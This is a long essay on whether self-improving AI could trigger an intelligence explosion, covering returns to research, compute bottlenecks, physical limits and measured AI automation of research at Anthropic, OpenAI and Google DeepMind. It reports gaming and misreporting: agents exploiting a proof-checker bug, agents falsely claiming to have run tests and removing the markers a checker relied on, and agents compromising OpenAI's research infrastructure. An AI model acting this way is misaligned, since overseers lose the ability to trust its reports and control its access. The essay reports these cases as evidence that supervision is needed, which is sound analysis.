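| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
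| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning and allocation) | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to modern AI. The 90% range for its $r$ runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with progress that either slows down or speeds up. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that $r$ was at least as high for language models as for vision.

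Eth and Davidson guess from this evidence that $r$ is between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computers were rapidly becoming more powerful and the model assumes that hardware doesn't improve. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" under these conditions and say that nobody can be confident either way. That seems about right because the threshold is well inside the range, and I would not draw a more confident conclusion from the central estimates.

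The main weakness is the measure of research. A count of researchers leaves out how good they are and how much computing each has for experiments. In the field described earlier, software doubled six times and the number of researchers implied four doublings of research, so $r$ was 1.5. If experiments mattered as much as people did, and the true total of research had doubled eight times, $r$ would be 0.75 and we would expect progress to slow down.

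Other errors push the estimate up or down by unknown amounts. The vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a program, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. On the other hand, efficiency figures leave out most of models' new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think have mattered more than the efficiency gains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that the estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to above 1, and calls the measures of both research and progress "very imperfect".

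Several papers with similar numbers are not separate pieces of evidence if they rely on the same estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, acknowledges that it and the earlier report both draw heavily on the same set of 2024 estimates.

### More than one loop

AI could also improve things other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so this can happen even if software research would not be enough on its own.

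Suppose, to simplify, that AI does all the research on both software and chips. Each doubling of total research in both fields doubles software efficiency 0.8 times and available computing 0.3 times. Either feedback loop would slow down by itself. But the number of AI researchers depends on efficiency multiplied by computing, so it doubles 1.1 times for each doubling of research, which is just enough for progress to accelerate.

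Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When they fully automated software research and automated 5% of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends on those settings and is not an independent measurement of $r$. If the trends used for calibration misstate how much research costs, the six-year estimate will be wrong too.

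Past trends may also be a poor guide because they come from years when research and computing power grew together fairly steadily, whereas automation would multiply the researchers and leave computing power almost unchanged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside such steady growth as future work, and suggests surveys and field experiments inside AI companies. For example, to test directly whether extra researchers help much without extra computing power, a company could give comparable teams different amounts of it and compare how much each team improves the software.

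## Could self-improvement go on without end?

Self-improvement could not continue without limit, because physics, logic and mathematics restrict what any machine can do, and practical obstacles would probably slow it long before it reached those limits. How far it would get first is an open question. "Unending" improvement can mean that there is always another improvement to make, or that the system will eventually pass any level we name. A system can improve forever without getting very far, so the first claim does not imply the second, although people often treat them as the same.

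### Improving forever without passing 2

Walsh illustrates this with a system whose gains keep halving. Suppose its ability starts at 1, the first improvement adds 0.5, and every later one adds half as much as the one before. The total is then

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 2$$

After ten improvements the system has reached about 1.999, and no later one takes it past 2.

The ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a fraction $q$ of the one before, the ceiling is $1 + \frac{0.5}{1-q}$. That gives 2 when $q$ is 0.5, 6 when it is 0.9, and 51 when it is 0.99.

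Shrinking gains can continue without the total ever reaching a ceiling. If a system starts at 1 and its gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the gains shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes any number. It passes 2 after three gains and 10 only after 12,366. Showing that AI research has diminishing returns therefore does not prove that it has a ceiling, and progress could be slow even without one.

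### How far computers are from the physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In a warm room, at 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer's principle therefore limits how much ordinary computing a given amount of energy can power.

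An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and does roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough energy to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If we guess roughly that one operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses some 240,000 times the minimum. Today's kind of transistor would probably reach its own limits well before engineers closed that gap. The minimum applies only to erasing bits, so circuits that avoided erasing them could in theory use even less energy.

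Bremermann's limit restricts computing speed. The mathematician Hans Bremermann combined quantum physics with Einstein's equation for the energy in matter and concluded that a kilogram of computer can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. With the same guess of a thousand bits per operation, a one-kilogram chip as fast as an H100 is below this limit by a factor of about 10³². A related result, the Bekenstein bound, limits how much information a given space can hold with a given amount of energy.

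Hardware is much closer to the limit set by the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so better engineering could make them at most 1.5 times as fast. The limit also restricts how large a fast mind can be. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would seem like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. If such a mind were spread across the planet, its parts would have to work mostly on their own.

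Hutter notes that computers in 2012 were so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would still transform the world almost beyond recognition.

### Problems that no speed can solve

Some problems would remain unsolvable even on an infinitely fast computer. The best known is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that nobody can write one. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

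No general procedure can decide, for every possible way an AI might rewrite its own program, whether the new version will behave as intended. An AI could still prove that many particular rewrites are safe and useful. Genewein and colleagues note a similar limit on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, there may be helpful changes that it can never prove helpful.

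Other problems are solvable but take too long, and Walsh writes that even exponential improvement is not enough for some of them. Suppose a computer finds the shortest route through a number of towns by trying every order. Going from 20 towns to 21 multiplies the work by 21, so if computers double in speed every year, it takes about 4.4 years of progress before they can handle the extra town in the same time. Going from 100 towns to 101 takes about 6.7 years.

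A better method can avoid most of that work. By 2006, researchers had found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip design and proved that no shorter one exists, although they could never have tried every order. Walsh accepts that complexity results mostly describe the worst case and that AI relies on shortcuts that usually work, but he thinks even a superhuman machine will find no good shortcut for some kinds of problem. He may well be right, but it is hard to tell in advance which problems these are. Genewein and colleagues point out that often the only way to learn how good an approximation is possible is to find it and run it. They conclude that the theoretical limits are real but of little use in predicting whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

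### The most intelligent agent possible

Hutter asks whether intelligence has an upper bound, whatever the hardware. In chess it does, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He and Shane Legg proposed defining intelligence as an agent's average success over all computable environments. This measure also has a maximum, which is reached by an agent called AIXI.

AIXI is an idealised agent that exists only as mathematics. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more likely. After each observation, it rules out the environments that don't fit and adjusts the odds of the rest. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future, averaged across the remaining environments. It explores only when it expects what it might learn to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

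No agent can have a higher average score than AIXI, although a specialist may beat it in a particular environment. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average, which limits how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence. But no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish, so real machines can only approach its score.

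Hutter writes that, taken at face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible. In the earlier toy test with four environments, the person scored 0.6875 out of a maximum of 1, so the best possible agent would score at most 45% more. Yet that small difference might separate someone who usually copes from someone who never fails. Hutter compares it to sport, where a fraction of a second can decide who wins everything.

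He also doubts that people are already near the maximum, but cannot rule it out. Kevin Kelly is more sceptical in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that everything physical is finite, including temperature and speed, so intelligence probably is too, and he asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence is finite, but that doesn't mean the limit is close. Temperature may also have a limit, but current theories break down only at about 10³² degrees, which is far hotter than any oven. There is also reason to expect that intelligence can go beyond the human level, because a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction.

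### Ideas that get harder to find

The next improvement might become too hard to find long before self-improvement reached such limits. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, studied several fields and found that each researcher typically achieves less as a field matures. Its best-known case is Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues report the paper's estimate that keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

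Walsh quotes a version of this argument from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called it the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the mind, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply the extra researchers. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little over a year. It could not train that many human researchers so quickly. The reply is incomplete, because faster research would also use up the easy ideas faster. An 18-fold increase that once sustained progress for four decades might sustain it for only a few years.

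The Moore's law figures are less discouraging than they seem. An 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over roughly the same period. By a rough version of the returns measure from the previous section, that is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of research, far above the threshold of 1. Chip progress would have slowed badly with a fixed number of researchers, but it might have sped up if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the workforce. This shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that AI research is above the threshold, because doubling transistors is not the same as doubling research ability.

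### Experiments that have to run

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading everything published, because researchers don't yet have the data. They need experiments, which often give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. By Amdahl's law, the time spent on experiments would limit the overall speedup from faster thinking.

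Waiting for experiments slows software research less than biology, since software experiments run on computers. But Genewein and colleagues expect even digital researchers to wait for larger and larger experiments, and building better chips requires factories.

They also describe a possible obstacle called the abstraction barrier, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. A modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If today's models can only recombine human concepts, they may need to form new ones from raw observations and test them against the world. Self-improvement would then advance at the speed of experimental science.

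The thought experiment is persuasive about a model that can only read. But Newton's successors also started without those concepts, and they found them by observing and experimenting. A model with instruments and a laboratory might do the same, so the abstraction barrier may slow AI systems without stopping them.

### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

Better software could multiply the number of AI researchers, but every experiment still needs computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

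How serious this is depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. A cleverer team might choose its experiments better or learn the same lesson from smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $K$ is the computing power for research and $L$ is the amount of labour, and both matter equally at the start, the total research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

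When $\sigma$ is 1, economists use $F = \sqrt{KL}$ instead. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power stays the same.

| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | about 30 times | about 250,000 times |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, even unlimited labour cannot push research past a ceiling, though the ceiling need not be low. It is 2 in the top row because computing power has a weight of one half, and it would be 10 if the weight were a tenth.

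*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a company that can easily replace them with computing power will buy more of it per researcher. The more strongly the company responds, the higher $\sigma$ is.

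They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted raw computing power, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper, but models grew so fast that each large experiment still became more expensive.

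Whitfill and Wu find a software explosion plausible if the higher figure is right. If the lower one is right, an explosion would require software research to be so self-reinforcing that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find hard to believe.

Neither figure deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if this ratio has changed over time, the lower estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

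Another calculation puts $\sigma$ at 1 and gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight. Doubling the number of researchers then yields only a third of a doubling in research effort. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third of their previous value, which is below the threshold of 1.

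*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It instead uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If research has returns of exactly 1, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. A rough calculation from companies' reports puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

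That is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but both percentages are very uncertain and the dispute is still open. In METR (2026), a note from an organisation that measures AI abilities, two of its authors write that the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI progress, but does not include this in its model.

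### Telling an improvement from a mistake

A self-improving system also has to judge which changes to keep, and this becomes harder as the gains shrink. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone makes that score vary by about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of one point. Detecting a gain half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many questions. In Walsh's example, where every gain is half the last, the number of questions needed would quadruple at each step.

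A larger problem is that an AI may raise its score without getting better. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training the next model on the accepted proofs would have taught it to cheat.

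When a system far exceeds human ability, people can't check its answers or compare them with human ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI create new tests, or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. They admit that scientific progress is a slow and noisy measure, and that nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

This obstacle is greater in some fields than in others. A computer can time a faster program in seconds, whereas it may take years to find out whether a new economic policy works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore considers a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, but not at most of what the wider economy needs. It also predicts temporary growth spurts. If AI speeds up only one part of training a model,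 for example, the other parts soon account for most of the cost. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these obstacles to argue against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it.

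He argues that ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that physical resources eventually limit growth. He also objects that even accelerating inputs may bring only modest gains in intelligence. Hardware improved exponentially for decades, but few people would say computers became more intelligent at the same rate. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, performance has tended to rise by steady increments while computing power multiplied.

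Eth and Davidson's estimates count indirectly against the point about ideas, because they allow for the possibility that the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work gets harder. The point about modest gains depends partly on how the gains are measured. Chess ratings may rise only steadily, but a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points, so a few steady gains can make an even match lopsided.

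Thorstad argues persuasively against growth that must keep accelerating through many doublings, because each obstacle could then stop it at many points. His case against a short burst is weaker, because a bottleneck that would certainly stop the process after thirty doublings might have little effect on the first five.

### A ceiling could still be far above people

Many researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously do not expect it to be endless. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but say that nobody knows where the levelling will begin. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider how far AI could progress before reaching effective physical limits in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Davidson and Houlden assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the process will fizzle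 out. They still think there is about a 60% chance that, before that, it would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

The claim that self-improvement would be unending is therefore the weakest part of the popular idea of a singularity, but it also matters least. The speed of light limits all travel, yet aircraft are still much faster than horses. If improvement stopped at twice human ability, as in Walsh's example, people might adapt fairly easily. If each gain were 99% of the one before, improvement would also level off, but at 51 times the starting point. To show that self-improvement poses no great challenge to people, one would have to show that it ends early, and no known physical or logical limit implies that it will.

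## How much of AI research still depends on people?

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and help run experiments there and at its rival OpenAI. People still choose what to investigate, decide which results to believe, approve the large training runs, and supply the chips and electricity. AI therefore speeds up the research that produces its successors, but can't yet do it alone.

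Published figures on this subject are easy to misread because AI could do the work without directing it, and could do both without being able to continue if people withdrew. If AI wrote every line of a company's code while people chose every experiment, it would do most of the work but direct none of it. If AI also chose the experiments but engineers had to fix its failures once a week, the research would still stop soon after they left.

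The usual term, "AI R&D automation", is too broad to help answer this question. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines it as any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. This covers everything from a tool that completes a programmer's code to a machine that designs its own successor. Some people regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and they are right about much of what the definition covers.

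### From the question to the power station

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model learns more from the same text when training starts with easy documents and moves on to hard ones. They have to design a test, write the code, train some small models and decide whether any difference is real. Then they have to persuade someone to risk a full-size training run on the idea. The table shows roughly how AI and people divide this work in late 2026.

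| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Helps staff produce more ideas than they can pursue | Set the priorities |
| Designing the experiment | Plans whole series of experiments towards a fixed goal | Set the goal and the measure of success |
| Writing the code | Writes most of it | Direct and review it |
| Running the experiment | Monitors runs and repairs crashes | Step in when an agent goes wrong |
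| Judging the results | Compares scores and helps with the analysis | Decide which results to trust and which ideas to drop |
| Approving a training run | Helps to test the model | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |
| Supplying chips and power | Improves parts of chip designs | Build and pay for factories, data centres and power stations |

The research step in the top row is the least automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text from the company's coding agents by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This probably understates AI's influence a little, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities.

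Experiment design has changed more. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* described AI systems that relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. In April 2026, Anthropic published a case in which AI agents designed every experiment. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company asked them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model was expected to perform at least as well as the weak model, and at most as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

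If those two results were 60 and 80 points, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the real gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked about ten times as many hours, but they cost only $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

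Anthropic also tested judgement within a project. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude, its AI model, had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated the best model's suggestion better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025.

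Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than they do. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model like this would be useful as a second opinion, but a team that always followed it would often give up a good plan for a worse one.

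AI is much better at keeping experiments running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance at these has fallen in 2026, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

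People still decide whether a large training run goes ahead, as they did at OpenAI last summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to train its models. It then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that reduction, so stopping particular runs did not reduce the total amount of training by much.

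### AlphaEvolve and the program that keeps score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, automates the middle steps of this process for one kind of problem. It can work on anything that an engineer can write as a program and score automatically. A run goes like this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
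2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version that did well and shows it to Google's Gemini language models, along with a few other versions as inspiration.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the changed version and records how well it does.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in a database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

The search can succeed even if most of the proposed changes are useless, because the scoring program rejects them with little computation. The database also keeps some versions that score slightly worse but work differently, since they may lead to better ones later. A search that always started from the current best version could get stuck.

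One of AlphaEvolve's problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Jobs need different mixtures of processing power and memory, so a machine can run out of memory while several of its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning the jobs, and Google DeepMind reported that it recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The formula was also simple enough for engineers to read and check, which matters because a mistake could affect every data centre.

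The system also sped up one of the matrix multiplication routines used to train Gemini by 23%, which produced the 1% cut in training time mentioned earlier. The two figures are compatible if the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time. A routine that runs 23% faster finishes in about 81% of the time, and 19% of a twentieth is about 1%.

One of Anthropic's results also measures only part of the work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should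 read it as a speedup of real training. Google's engineers had presumably already worked hard on Gemini's training code, so even a 1% improvement was valuable.

People choose the problem AlphaEvolve works on, decide what counts as a better answer, and put the result into use. The scoring program is especially important because AlphaEvolve optimizes for whatever that program measures. If an engineer forgot to make it check for correct answers, the search might well find a routine that is fast but wrong. AlphaEvolve helps Gemini's developers, but a run does not retrain the Gemini models that propose the changes. People have to train the next model and connect it to AlphaEvolve.

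### A coding agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to the popular picture of self-improvement, because it changes its own program. It is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which must prove that a change will help before making it. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests it.

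The system starts with a coding agent made up of a language model, which does the reasoning, and ordinary code. The code gives the model tools, such as a way to edit files, and instructions for approaching a task. The system can rewrite this code, but the language model never changes.

In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring agents that scored well and have few descendants. The system examines a record of a task the agent failed and suggests one new feature that might have helped. The agent writes this feature into a copy of its own code. The copy attempts a set of programming problems, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system can therefore return to an old agent that once looked unpromising, much as AlphaEvolve can return to an old program.

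After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. The original agent had solved 20%. On a second test, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were sensible and rather ordinary, such as better ways to view and edit part of a file, and the ability to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

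Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same. It did worse than the full system, which suggests that the full system's agents got better at improving agents. This makes the Darwin Gödel Machine a small case of recursive self-improvement, unlike AlphaZero, whose learning rule never changed.

But it can improve only how the agent uses its language model. If the model can't understand a bug, a better file viewer may not help. Much larger gains could come from a better language model, but training one takes far more data and computing than this experiment used. The people who ran the experiment also chose the tests that defined success and wrote the rules for selecting agents from the archive. The agents could not change those rules.

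One incident shows why people supervised the system. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run, so the researchers asked the system to fix this and used a program to check for false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the program relied on. The false claims continued, and only somebody who read the code would have noticed.

### What the laboratories count

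Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

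Claude can write 80% of a researcher's code without doing 80% of her research. Suppose she used to spend half her time writing code, and Claude now writes 80% of that code instantly. She saves 40% of her time and works about 1.7 times as fast. If checking Claude's code takes a quarter of the saved time, the speedup falls to about 1.4 times. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck, although automated reviewers now do some of it.

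The amount of code is an even poorer measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company accepts that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Staff surveys also give high figures. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), which measures AI abilities, had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

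In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that tries to cover all of the company's research. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with nobody involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction.

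"Leads" is an unfortunate word for AL4, because the person who leads a project normally decides what it is for, and at AL4 somebody else has usually made that decision. The 26% therefore mostly covers carrying out the work, along with some of the smaller decisions. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no measured area at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but they might overrate the contributions of other copies of themselves or underrate decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be entirely rating error if the method stayed the same, though the exact level is less certain.

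On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't specify what share of research the system does. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Time an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as time that leads to a discovery.

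OpenAI also used an AI classifier to find out how often agents succeed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but even this "intern" often needs human help to finish what would be a day's work for a person. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

### Two results that the experts rejected

The companies' most impressive examples have a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6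 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research, and the original authors may have been stricter judges than an average reviewer, since they had already thought hard about the same questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released better models since July. But the study separates skills that the companies' figures tend to combine. Agents wrote all the code in both projects, but neither project produced findings that an expert would accept.

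In Anthropic's experiment on weak and strong models, by contrast, people had chosen a score to measure progress on the question before the agents began, and the agents raised it more than two human researchers did. Much of the skill in research lies in finding a score worth raising, or in noticing that a higher score doesn't mean what it seems to.

Anthropic replies that this skill may matter less than researchers think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still supplied nearly all of the judgement. That seems plausible for progress within an established approach. It gives less reason to expect AI to keep improving after that approach stops producing gains, because further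 progress would then require another major idea.

### How much faster is the research going?

The share of work that AI does is only indirect evidence about speed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR, an outside organization, published a newer estimate on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from 12 August to 29 October.

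Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of AI tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to METR's main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

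METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain as well. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is a large increase but less than a doubling, which makes the September statement and the November estimate easier to reconcile.

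Other figures from this autumn are similar. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the estimate in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times. He thinks METR's result confirms what the companies' own staff had been saying, and that on a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

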